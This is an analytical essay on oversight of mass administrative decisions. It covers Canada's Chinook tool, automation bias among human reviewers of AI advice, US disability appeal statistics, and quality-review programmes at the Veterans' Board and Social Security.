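Canada's immigration department introduced a simpler tool, Chinook, in 2018 to speed up decisions on visas and permits. It copies details from many applications into a spreadsheet, where an officer can read them in rows and choose standard phrases for the refusal notes. The department says Chinook does not use AI or make decisions. But a department official's evidence in the *Ocran* case indicated that officers did not keep the working spreadsheets, which makes it hard to establish later what an officer looked at.

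In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that Chinook had made the refusal unfair. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the material, which goes further than the department's account of the tool. But he found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the court had to judge whether it was reasonable, whatever software the officer had used.

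That approach helps applicants, who can win without proving how the software works. In *Patel* (2020), a study permit case, another judge of the same court accepted that visa officers must make many decisions but still required their reasons to respond to the applicant's evidence. But plausible wording can pass this kind of review even if the officer never read the file. This may not happen often with Chinook's stock phrases, since a judge can see when a phrase ignores the evidence. A language model can mention every document in the file, so judges would catch far fewer unread files through the same review.

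### Can an official delegate the thinking?

Pasquale argues that officials have a legal duty to think through a case and can't delegate that duty. The main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case from 1995 about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women had objected that the site was sacred, and a statute required the minister to consider their representations. The minister relied on a summary instead. The judges said that staff could help a minister find the facts and arguments in the material, but that the minister had to know its contents and evaluate them personally. A minister who reads only a summary, Justice Susan Kiefel wrote, is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

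It is usually hard to prove that an official did not consider a case, but sometimes the time spent is evidence enough. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian minister had cancelled two people's visas after receiving more than 700 pages of material. The evidence showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases combined, and the court held that this was too short for the active consideration the law required. By that reasoning, a log showing 1.2 seconds per case would be strong evidence against a public official.

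American law has a similar principle but makes it difficult to enforce. In 1936 the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been questioned about how he reached his decision. A claimant who suspects that an official merely signed a draft may therefore have no way to find out.

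One objection is that judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world they have experienced, while a language model predicts words. He adds that even a good clerk's memo would not satisfy a duty like the one in *Tickner*. The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the software is. But the statute in *Tickner* gave the decision to one minister, and many statutes let large numbers of staff decide. Pasquale accepts this, and suggests that if there are too many cases for one person to consider, the legislature should share the duty among more people.

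The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, raises a more basic challenge. He argues that rubber-stamping can be a reasonable way to get good decisions at a tolerable cost. If a draft is usually better than what a tired official would write, careful reconsideration might make the results worse. Someone who values review only for accuracy should take that possibility seriously. Mashaw thinks people are owed reasons as a matter of respect, and on that view an accurate draft that nobody has thought about would still be inadequate.

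### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

People tend to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and professional training does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

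Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The doctors saw a language model's advice on test cases and were free to ignore it. Those who saw sound advice scored about 85% on diagnosis, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

Reviewers also seem poor at noticing discrimination, though organisations often present human oversight as a remedy for it. In a European Commission study, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated by gender as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants. Without AI advice they chose white and non-white candidates at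 similar rates, but when a simulated AI system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

These experiments mostly used planted or simulated advice, so newer models do not make their findings obsolete. Better software may even make review harder, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Looking for objects is much simpler than checking a benefit claim, but a reviewer who has agreed with 99 good drafts in a row is also looking for something rare.

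The best contrary evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which used a model to score the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. The workers had other information about the family and could depart from the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) likewise found no general automation bias in three Dutch experiments, one with civil servants. Participants trusted an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert.

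Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better alone and to worsen them when the AI was. So adding a reviewer to accurate software can make its decisions less accurate, unless the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

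### What real review would take

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, with no breaks. Assuming a working year of 250 days, an agency with a million cases would need these numbers of reviewers:

| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for a million cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 83 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 42 |
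| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 1, for about two months |

If an agency announces human review of a million decisions a year and employs 20 reviewers, they have less than two and a half minutes for each decision. Anyone can calculate this without access to the software if the agency publishes its caseload and staffing. Ten minutes may be plenty to check an income figure but far too little to review a contested medical history. An agency without enough reviewer time for every case could review only the refusals, as promised under WISeR, or only the decisions that depend on judgement.

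Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being penalized. A target like the one in the UnitedHealth documents would leave them almost no discretion, and a daily case quota might do the same. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in October 2025 would require healthcare employers to let clinicians override AI recommendations and would protect them from retaliation, according to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025). Under the bill, an employer could still lose money on each override, as a WISeR contractor can.

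The Allegheny workers could catch wrong scores partly because they had information the model lacked. A reviewer who sees only a score, or a summary by the same software that made the recommendation, has little to check it against. Reviewers need the original file and, where possible, a chance to contact the claimant. Hiding the recommendation at first may also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it, although they liked doing so less.

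Finally, agencies should publish how often reviewers override the software, separately for approvals and refusals. These figures would help courts apply the *SCHUFA* test. A rate near zero means either that the software is almost always right or that the reviewers are not really checking. But a high rate doesn't prove that review works. Suppose software gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 50 of those mistakes but also overturn 45 of the 900 correct decisions. They would override 95 decisions, yet the number of errors would fall only from 100 to 95.

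An agency can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by occasionally giving them a recommendation it knows is wrong, then correcting the case before any letter goes out. Airports test their security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers miss most of the planted mistakes, they are probably missing real ones too.

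## What do individual appeals correct, and what do they miss?

When an agency's staff miss a mistake, it is usually up to the person who received the decision to challenge it. The US disability programmes offer good evidence of how well this works, because the Social Security Administration publishes the outcomes of claims at each level of appeal. It runs two programmes with much the same medical test. Disability insurance covers people who have paid in through their work, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) covers people with very little money.

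### How many people appeal, and how many win

About 1.88 million workers applied for disability insurance in 2020. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* shows that about 706,000 of them failed on non-medical grounds, such as too little recent work. State offices assessed the rest medically and refused about 781,000. By the middle of 2024, appeals had turned roughly 195,000 of these refusals, or one in four, into approvals. About a third of everyone who passed the medical test did so only on appeal.

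The chance of winning varies a great deal from stage to stage.

| Stage | Claims counted | Decisions | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medical decision | Workers who applied for insurance in 2020 | 1,175,098 | 34% |
| Reconsideration by another examiner | Adults who applied for SSI in 2020 | 315,043 | 10% |
| Hearing or later | Adults who applied for SSI in 2020 | 199,199 | 38% |
| Hearing | Both programmes, year to July 2026 | 355,317 | 58% |

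According to the Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report*, 73% of adults who were refused SSI at reconsideration appealed again.

The two hearing figures differ partly because they count dismissals differently. The SSI tables treat a dismissed appeal, such as when someone misses the hearing, as a refusal. The 58% comes from Chronicle Legal, a company that compiles the agency's data, and covers only decisions. In fiscal 2025 judges approved a similar share of the 328,805 claims they decided, but they closed 394,479 cases in total, according to Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Disability ALJ Statistics & Approval Rates*. If the others were dismissals, as seems likely, about 49% of people who reached this stage won.

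The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council turns down most requests to review a judge's decision, and few claimants then sue. In fiscal 2012, claimants took about 13% of the council's appealable decisions to court, according to the agency's *Appeals to Court as a Percentage of Appealable AC Dispositions*. Those who win in court usually get a remand, an order sending the case back for a new decision. *Disability Programs*, a 2007 Government Accountability Office report, found that 66% of people who obtained a remand eventually got benefits.

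### Why the reversal rate misleads

The 58% is the share of appealed decisions that judges overturn, so it doesn't show that examiners get most cases wrong. This reversal rate can be very different from the error rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals them.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000,000 claims, 50,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% appeal, and of those correctly refused, 3% appeal. Appeal judges overturn 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them and, for simplicity, none of the correct ones. The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row changes one assumption.

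| Situation | Appeals by wrongly refused people | Other appeals | Refusals overturned | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 28,500 | 4,000 | 11.9% | 46,000 |
| Unclear notices halve appeals by wrongly refused people | 2,500 | 28,500 | 2,000 | 6.5% | 48,000 |
| Clearer notices double those appeals | 10,000 | 28,500 | 8,000 | 20.8% | 42,000 |
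| The agency makes twice as many mistakes | 10,000 | 27,000 | 8,000 | 21.6% | 92,000 |

At the starting point, the reversal rate is more than double the true error rate of 5%, yet 92% of the wrong refusals stand. If the agency's letters become harder to understand, the reversal rate falls to 6.5% and more wrong refusals stand. An agency that published only its reversal rate could present the lower rate as an improvement.

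The last two rows have almost the same reversal rate, but one agency has improved its letters and the other has doubled its mistakes. To tell them apart, someone would have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Who gives up

Nobody has a list of wrongly refused people, so it is hard to find out how many of them appeal. But appeal rates vary widely between groups. Among children who applied for SSI in 2020 and lost at reconsideration, 36% appealed again, half the rate for adults, according to the Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2026 SSI Annual Report*. One possible reason is that a child depends on a parent having the time and confidence to appeal.

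Even more families may give up after the first refusal. Social Security Administration figures show that the agency initially refused 283,863 children who applied in 1993, and only 27% of their families appealed. About 22,000 children, or 29% of those who appealed, eventually won. If the other 208,000 had appealed and won only a third as often, another 20,000 children would have received benefits.

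Appeals can be much rarer outside the disability system. The health research group KFF found that patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of the treatment requests that private Medicare plans refused in 2023, but won more than 80% of those appeals.

Delay also discourages people. The law professors Gelbach and Marcus (2018) calculate in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* that a disability claimant may spend more than 1,000 days on a claim before being able to sue. Someone whose health has worsened can file a new claim, but has to drop any pending appeal to do so. That may be sensible for someone very sick, but it leaves the original mistake uncorrected.

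Having a lawyer or other representative probably makes a large difference. About 29% of claimants had one at the first decision in fiscal 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *Representative Rates by Adjudicative Level* (2025). The Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that judges approved claimants with representatives at nearly three times the rate of those without. Some of that gap must reflect lawyers choosing stronger claims, since they normally get paid only if the client wins. But Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, found that early representation led to earlier awards for people who would otherwise have won only on appeal, and discouraged unpromising appeals. Lawyers have less reason to take cases to federal court because, as Gelbach and Marcus point out, an appeal there takes them much more time than a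 hearing.

### The luck of the judge

Success at a hearing also depends on who decides the case. Chronicle Legal reports that judges' approval rates range from under 40% to over 90%. Hearing offices generally assign cases in rotation, so judges in the same office should see similar claims. But TRAC's *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts*, an older study by a research group at Syracuse University, found large gaps between judges within the same office. In Middlesboro, Kentucky, the most generous of nine judges had an approval rate 50.5 percentage points above the strictest. The middle half of the judges there differed by only 8.6 points, so a few unusual judges accounted for most of the gap. San Juan's gap was one of the smallest TRAC found in the country, but it was still 19.1 points.

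In a 2017 report, the Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical claimant's chance of approval could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, even after accounting for differences between claimants and hearing offices. If two judges would decide the same claim differently, a reversal is weak evidence that the examiner made a mistake.

Appeals are also one-sided, because the agency generally can't appeal when a judge grants benefits. In fiscal 2010 David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, approved 1,280 of the 1,284 claims he decided. None of the 1,280 winners had reason to complain, and the agency, which had a large backlog, kept sending old cases to his office. A whistleblower eventually went to the *Wall Street Journal*, and Daugherty later admitted taking kickbacks from a local lawyer. Warshawsky and Marchand estimated that benefits wrongly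 granted across the country from 2005 to 2014 would cost $72 billion, though any estimate depends on disputed judgements about which approvals were wrong.

Congress held hearings about the scandal, and the agency tightened its supervision of judges. Among adults who appealed beyond reconsideration, 54% of those who had applied for SSI in 2008 won, compared with 39% of those who had applied in 2012. The recession had brought in more applicants, some probably with weaker claims, but judges had probably become stricter too. Examiners are unlikely to have become that much more accurate in four years.

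### Why courts send back so many cases

Gelbach and Marcus first studied disability lawsuits for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work. They analysed court decisions statistically and interviewed federal judges, lawyers and agency staff, including 24 administrative law judges. Claimants filed nearly 20,000 of these lawsuits in 2015, and their chances depended heavily on where they lived. Federal judges had recently sent about 70% of cases back to the agency in Brooklyn and about 20% in Little Rock.

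The resulting report, *A Study of Social Security Litigation in the Federal Courts* (2016), found that judges' ideology, how urban a district was and the caseloads of its administrative law judges had little association with the results. Judges in the same district tended to decide alike, although Krent and Morris (2016), in *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals*, found that federal judges were inconsistent in the same ways as the agency's own judges. Part of the variation followed the boundaries of the regional appeal courts. The agency rarely asks those courts to correct a district judge, partly because the Solicitor General has to approve each appeal. It filed only one in fiscal 2014.

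Gelbach and Marcus suspect that much of the remaining variation starts inside the agency, because some hearing offices produce worse decisions and so leave their local courts with worse cases. In a low-remand district, the office they looked at had stable management and judges who tended to stay. In a high-remand district, most of the hearing-office staff they spoke to described a more troubled workplace, with volatile management and badly written decisions. Two districts are too few to prove the point, and they present it as a hypothesis. If they are right, the agency could use remand rates to find offices that need help.

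Courts and agencies also work under different pressures. An administrative law judge spends about two and a half hours on a case in total, and a staff writer spends another eight drafting a refusal. Most of the administrative law judges interviewed first looked at a file between a day and a week before the hearing. A federal judge and a clerk can spend a week on one case. Some remands would therefore happen even if the agency did its job reasonably well.

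### Are the courts worth what they cost?

Mashaw and colleagues concluded in 1978 that the benefits of court review in disability cases did not justify its costs. Federal judges see only claims that the agency has refused, so a fairly weak claim may look strong to them. An administrative law judge who has also seen hundreds of clear approvals has a better sense of what is normal. Mashaw's group recommended a specialised court instead. *Alternative Approaches to Judicial Review of Social Security Disability Cases* (Verkuil and Lubbers, 2002) supported the idea.

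Gelbach and Marcus think federal judges are better at spotting bad decisions than this suggests. Each year the agency asks to take back about 15% of the cases in court because its lawyers decide they can't defend them. But Gelbach and Marcus estimated that the net benefit of correcting individual cases was close to zero. On one set of assumptions, court review was worth just $11 million a year more than it cost.

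This estimate probably undervalues the courts. It assumes that about 4,280 people a year receive benefits they are entitled to because of a remand, and credits each with $1,500 a month for only 12 months, a total of $77 million. Many disabled people receive benefits for far longer, and someone who wins after years of appeals can expect a large back payment. The estimate also omits the cost of raising taxes to pay for these rightful benefits, which favors the courts. If we correct both points and keep the article's other assumptions, court review pays for itself as long as the average winner receives at least a little under four years of benefits, including back payments. It seems quite likely that the average winner receives that much.

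Even so, the money might do more good elsewhere. The agency paid $38 million towards successful claimants' legal fees in fiscal 2015, and that had risen to $53 million by 2025, according to *EAJA Awards For 2025* (2026). Gelbach and Marcus calculate that the 2015 sum would have covered the salaries of about 240 more administrative law judges. If the lighter workload had then prevented just seven mistakes per judge, the hiring would have done more than the courts, which sent back about six cases per judge. But once benefits and support staff are included, using figures from elsewhere in their article, the money would have paid for only about 126 judges. Nobody knows how many mistakes they would have prevented.

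### Using single cases to find recurring faults

Gelbach and Marcus nevertheless defend court review, because they think earlier studies overlooked one of its main benefits. A court that hears hundreds of similar appeals can notice recurring faults and press the agency to fix them. The two call this "problem-oriented oversight", after a style of policing that looks for the causes behind repeated crimes.

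They distinguish a one-off error, such as missing a doctor's note in a 600-page file, from a problem in how the agency works. Before 2012, for example, the agency's decision-writing software inserted a badly worded paragraph that suggested the judge had assessed the claimant's credibility improperly. This looked like one judge's mistake in a single decision, but courts that saw the paragraph repeatedly could tell that the fault was in the template.

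Gelbach and Marcus propose that courts record, for each administrative law judge, how often claimants allege each such fault and how often the court agrees. If one judge had high rates for every fault, the judge might be the problem. High rates throughout one office would suggest bad management there, while a high rate for one fault across all offices would suggest a bad national policy. They knew of no court that did this systematically, although a Wisconsin judge once included pages of statistics in a ruling that criticised the agency.

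There would often be too few lawsuits to evaluate an individual administrative law judge. Claimants filed 18,779 lawsuits in fiscal 2013, or about 14 per judge. Over three years that makes about 42 cases per judge, of which perhaps half, or 21, would involve a given fault. Among 21 cases, the difference between 33% and 60% is the difference between 7 cases and 13, which could partly be chance. The method should work better for whole offices and national policies, where courts can combine many more cases.

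Courts also need some way to make the agency respond. In the early 1980s, when the agency cut off benefits for hundreds of thousands of people, the share of cases that courts sent back rose from 19% to nearly 60% in four years. That rise made the faults in its policies on mental illness easy to see. Judges can also name officials who repeatedly decide cases badly, or threaten the agency's lawyers with sanctions. The federal appeals court for the western states went further and penalized one common fault. If an administrative law judge rejected the opinion of a claimant's own doctor without a good explanation, courts had to accept that opinion as true. If that opinion was enough to prove disability, the claimant won without another hearing. Lawyers for claimants in Queens, New York, also quoted dozens of critical rulings in a class action.

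The agency has made it harder for its staff to learn from the courts. In 2013 it told administrative law judges and decision writers not to consider district court rulings, because it wanted them to follow one national policy. When a court sends a case back, the judge sees the ruling but the person who drafted the faulty decision does not. Some judges, such as those in the low-remand office, got around this by circulating a summary of their local court's rulings twice a year.

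People who never appeal have the most to gain if the agency does learn from appeals. Notice & Comment's *Gelbach and Marcus on Judicial “Problem-Oriented Oversight” of Mass Agency Adjudication* makes this argument about immigrants, many of whom have no lawyer to spot a mistake. Its author admits that his own work on the subject draws on small datasets and "a fair amount of intuition". Courts hear only from people who sue, so a fault that mostly affects people without lawyers may never come before a court.

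### What only an appeal can do

Suppose a warehouse worker with epilepsy applies for disability benefits. The medical file mentions two seizures a year, so the examiner refuses the claim. At the hearing, the worker's sister explains that the seizures happen every week and that the worker hid this from the doctor for fear of losing a driving licence. The neurologist then confirms the frequency with new tests, and the judge approves the claim.

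The examiner made a reasonable decision on the evidence in the file, and a colleague who re-checked that file would probably mark the decision correct. Only someone who knew about the other seizures could show that the result was wrong. This is another reason not to treat every reversal as an examiner's mistake.

The hearing is usually the claimant's best chance to add missing information, because federal courts normally work from the agency's record. The judge can also ask follow-up questions that are not on the form.

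An appeal also gives a wrongly refused person their benefits. In the invented example, an agency that carefully checked 1,000 randomly chosen refusals could estimate its error rate fairly well, but it would find only about 50 of the 50,000 people it had wrongly refused. Appeals correct 4,000 of those 50,000 refusals.

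## Does internal quality control make mass decisions more accurate?

Appeals correct mistakes only for the people who bring them, so an agency that wants to make fewer mistakes has to look for them itself. Jerry Mashaw made this case in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), four years after *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing. He argued that hearings could not secure accuracy in a mass programme, because many claimants cannot use a hearing well and a win for one does little for the next person refused through the same mistake. Accuracy would have to come mainly from managers designing the process carefully, measuring its errors and removing their causes, and he saw this work as part of what due process requires.

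American courts did not adopt this idea and still ask mainly whether each person had a fair opportunity to be heard. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, try to revive it for state courts, where banks and landlords with lawyers sue people who have none. They find some support in *Turner v. Rogers*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about a father facing jail over unpaid child support. The Court held that the state did not have to provide a lawyer but did need other safeguards, such as asking the father about his ability to pay.

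Mashaw's argument depends on a factual claim, that agencies can find their own errors and reduce them. Finding them is the easier part.

### How many decisions an agency needs to check

Suppose an agency thinks that about 5% of its decisions are wrong, and wants to know the figure to within one percentage point. It needs a random sample big enough that, 95 times in 100, the error rate in the sample will be within a point of the true one. The standard formula is:

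sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error. With p at 0.05 and m at 0.01, the agency has to check about 1,825 decisions. The formula does not include the size of the caseload, so the agency needs nearly the same sample for 100,000 decisions as for 10 million. If each check takes an hour, one reviewer could finish the sample in less than a year.

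But an accurate overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. Imagine that 2% of claimants have a rare illness, and a software fault makes half of the decisions about them wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%, which is within the one-point margin. In a caseload of a million, the agency would make 10,000 wrong decisions about this group instead of 1,000.

The sample would include about 36 people from the group. If someone looked at those 36 separately, 18 or so errors would be hard to miss, but they would have to think of checking that group. The sample is also too small to reveal a less extreme problem. If the group's error rate were 10%, twice the average, reviewers would find about four errors instead of the expected two, a difference that could easily be chance.

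The usual solution is a stratified sample, in which the agency divides its caseload into groups and samples randomly from each. Checking 400 decisions from the small group would measure a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points. The agency must then weight each group's result by its share of the caseload. If half of those 400 decisions were wrong and the agency pooled them with 1,825 from everyone else without weighting, it would report an overall error rate of 13% when the true rate was 5.9%.

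Agencies do get these details wrong. In 2002, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the sampling used by the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from US veterans who have been refused benefits. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), the Board then began to include decisions made near the end of the financial year but still had not corrected the weighting in its formula.

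Checking more decisions does not make up for reviewers who miss mistakes. If they recognise only half of the errors, an error rate of 5% will look like 2.5%. The margin of error does not account for a lenient standard of review, because it covers only the chance variation in which decisions are sampled.

### An experiment with veterans' appeals

GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* recounts that the Board began scoring its own accuracy in fiscal 1998. A team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random sample of between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases sent back by the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, the independent court that reviews the Board's decisions.

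Because the Board chose the drafts at random, it unintentionally set up an experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike except for the review. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed against fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court should have sent fewer of them back. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, made this comparison with nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

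A study of this size would probably have detected a substantial benefit. Even if the Board reviewed only 5% of the cases, it reviewed about 30,000. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions, chance would rarely move the appeal rate in a group of 30,000 by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

One reason for the failure is that the reviewers found so few errors. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and David Marcus report that the reviewers identified inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court still reversed or remanded about three-quarters of them.

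The three-quarters figure, like any reversal rate, is weak evidence about decisions that nobody appealed. The one-sixth figure is harder to dismiss because it comes from comparing two readings of the same decisions.

The standard was so lenient that the programme could not have achieved much even if judges had accepted every memo. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 drafts and find errors in 50. Veterans appeal against 80 of the 1,000 decisions, and the court sends back 60. If the 50 faulty drafts are no more likely than the others to end up in court, they account for about four of the appeals and three of the remands. Correcting all 50 would cut remands from 60 to 57, a change that would be difficult to detect even in this study.

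### Why the Board kept the programme

In their companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the programme "failed on its own terms" but was useful to the Board in another way. The reviewers meant to correct errors also produced the Board's official accuracy rate, and every error they recorded lowered it. For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Such figures also affect an agency's funding, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

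The team drew on internal records and interviews with officials to argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. David Ames, a member of the team who had run the review office, said that it had wasted some of the Board's best lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number".

But the Board had some encouragement to count errors narrowly. After the 2002 criticism, it stopped counting errors that could not have led the court to reverse or remand the decision, and GAO treated this as an improvement. That change alone would not explain why reviewers missed so many faults that did lead to remands.

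The accuracy rate also hardly changed as the workload rose. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. Judges were deciding 25 to 30 cases a week, and one told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." That pace leaves about an hour and a half for each case, and a typical file runs to thousands of pages.

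The experiment measured what happened in court, so it provides little evidence about veterans who never appealed. It also compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, so it would have missed any benefit that reached both. For example, a judge who learned something from a memo would presumably apply it to every later case, reviewed or not. But there is little sign of such learning in the court's results, since the court was still sending back about 80% of the appealed decisions several years later.

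Ames and colleagues propose redesigning the quality review rather than abandoning quality control, and they base their proposals on a pilot that Ames designed while he ran the office. They also want a mixture of pressure from courts, oversight by outside groups and better internal management.

### Can a decision be accurate if its reasons are poor?

The Board has continued to review randomly selected drafts. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that the reviewers looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable". Most of the reviewing lawyers, and their chief, had to agree that something was an error before they could send the judge a memo. The judge could ignore the memo, and nobody tracked whether judges made the corrections. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for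 two of the four years GAO examined.

In fiscal 2022, the reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled from the Board's newer appeals system, so the Board reported 91.9% accuracy. Over the same period, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

Both figures can be right. The Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If the court returns 80% of those, it returns about 6% of all decisions, which is less than the 8.1% error rate the Board itself reported. The reason to distrust the accuracy rate is instead the earlier finding that the court and the reviewers disagreed about the same decisions.

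Much of that disagreement is about the Board's reasons. By Curda's analysis, roughly three-quarters of the grounds for remand were failures to explain its findings adequately. The Board replied that the law does not define an adequate explanation, that many remands come from agreements between the two sides' lawyers, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions outright each year. Court officials told GAO that lawyers who agree to a remand are generally acknowledging that the department made a mistake or needs more information.

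If accuracy means only reaching the right result, the Board has a point, because a badly explained decision may still be correct. But reviewers would still need a way to tell whether it was correct, and a poor explanation makes that harder for them as well as for the veteran. Remands also add to the Board's workload, and cases returned by the court made up almost 14% of it in fiscal 2022.

The Board has changed some of its practices since then. Judges must now state in writing whether they accept a reviewer's criticism, and more than one official calculates the accuracy rate. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page updated as late as October 2024, still lists all four of the auditors' recommendations as open. One of them is to study whether the Board's judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board rejects it outright because it thinks such a study would threaten the judges'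 independence.

That objection would be strong if the Board planned to punish judges for unusual results, but GAO asked only for a study and accepted that some variation is legitimate. If one judge misreads a precedent and so approves far more claims for a certain disease, the Board can explain the precedent without telling the judge how to decide any particular claim.

Pressure for speed has continued elsewhere in the department. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", which veterans can request before going to the Board, has doubled since President Trump took office. The increase may partly reflect more decisions, so it does not measure the error rate, as a trustworthy sample would.

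### How Social Security looked for patterns

Staff who advised the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council used to describe the problems in each case in their own words, which made the problems difficult to count. The council's office then built an electronic form that takes staff through the disability rules step by step and stores their answers as data. The form uses a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes what the office did with the data. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to run the office.

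The office made "heat maps", tables with darker shading for more common errors. The rows listed reasons for remand and the columns listed hearing offices or courts, so staff could tell local problems from national ones, much as Gelbach and Marcus wanted courts to do.

Staff followed up with focused reviews, which examined in detail how a particular judge assessed evidence and applied the agency's policies. Staff found that almost all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts for getting through their cases, and these usually led to results that complied with policy but occasionally did not. Training can correct a bad shortcut, so the agency put training material online for each common reason for remand. It also gave judges a tool called "How MI Doing?", which shows them why their own cases were remanded and how their figures compare with those of other judges. Where the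 rules were unclear, the office proposed changes, and it made hundreds of them to the manual for hearings and appeals.

Social Security also seems to have been more willing than the Board to record its own failings. Its review found that 22% of the disability cases judges decided in 2011 contained errors or lacked adequate justification, according to a Senate statement reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *Opening Statement at PSI Hearing on Social Security Disability Programs*. The two agencies counted errors differently, so this doesn't show that Social Security's judges were worse than the Board's.

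This approach looks more promising than the Board's because it can fix the cause of an error as well as the draft where a reviewer found it. But the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker than the evidence that the Board's programme did not. The appeals office raised its output from 94 cases per staff member in fiscal 2009 to 161 in fiscal 2017, which shows that it became faster but not whether it became more accurate. There was no random comparison like the one at the Board, so it is hard to know how many errors the feedback prevented.

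### Software that checks drafts

A lawyer on the appeals staff proposed the agency's most ambitious tool, a program called Insight. It reads the text of a decision, extracts the findings, and compares them with each other, with the agency's rules and with data from the case system. It can flag about 30 kinds of problem. If a draft relies on a rule for people aged 50 and over, for example, the program can look up the claimant's date of birth and warn the writer that the claimant is 47. It does not recommend an outcome or suggest how to fix the problems it flags.

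Insight works partly because disability decisions are regular. The rules set out five steps in a fixed order, and staff write their decisions from templates, so the software can locate each conclusion. Appeals-level staff have had Insight since 2017, and hearing-level staff have had it since 2018.

The best figures on Insight's effects come from an SSA OIG audit, *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The appeals office had studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the software. Analysts who used it recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Their superiors returned 12.6% of their cases for more work, compared with 21.5% for the others, and they finished each case 4.7 days sooner.

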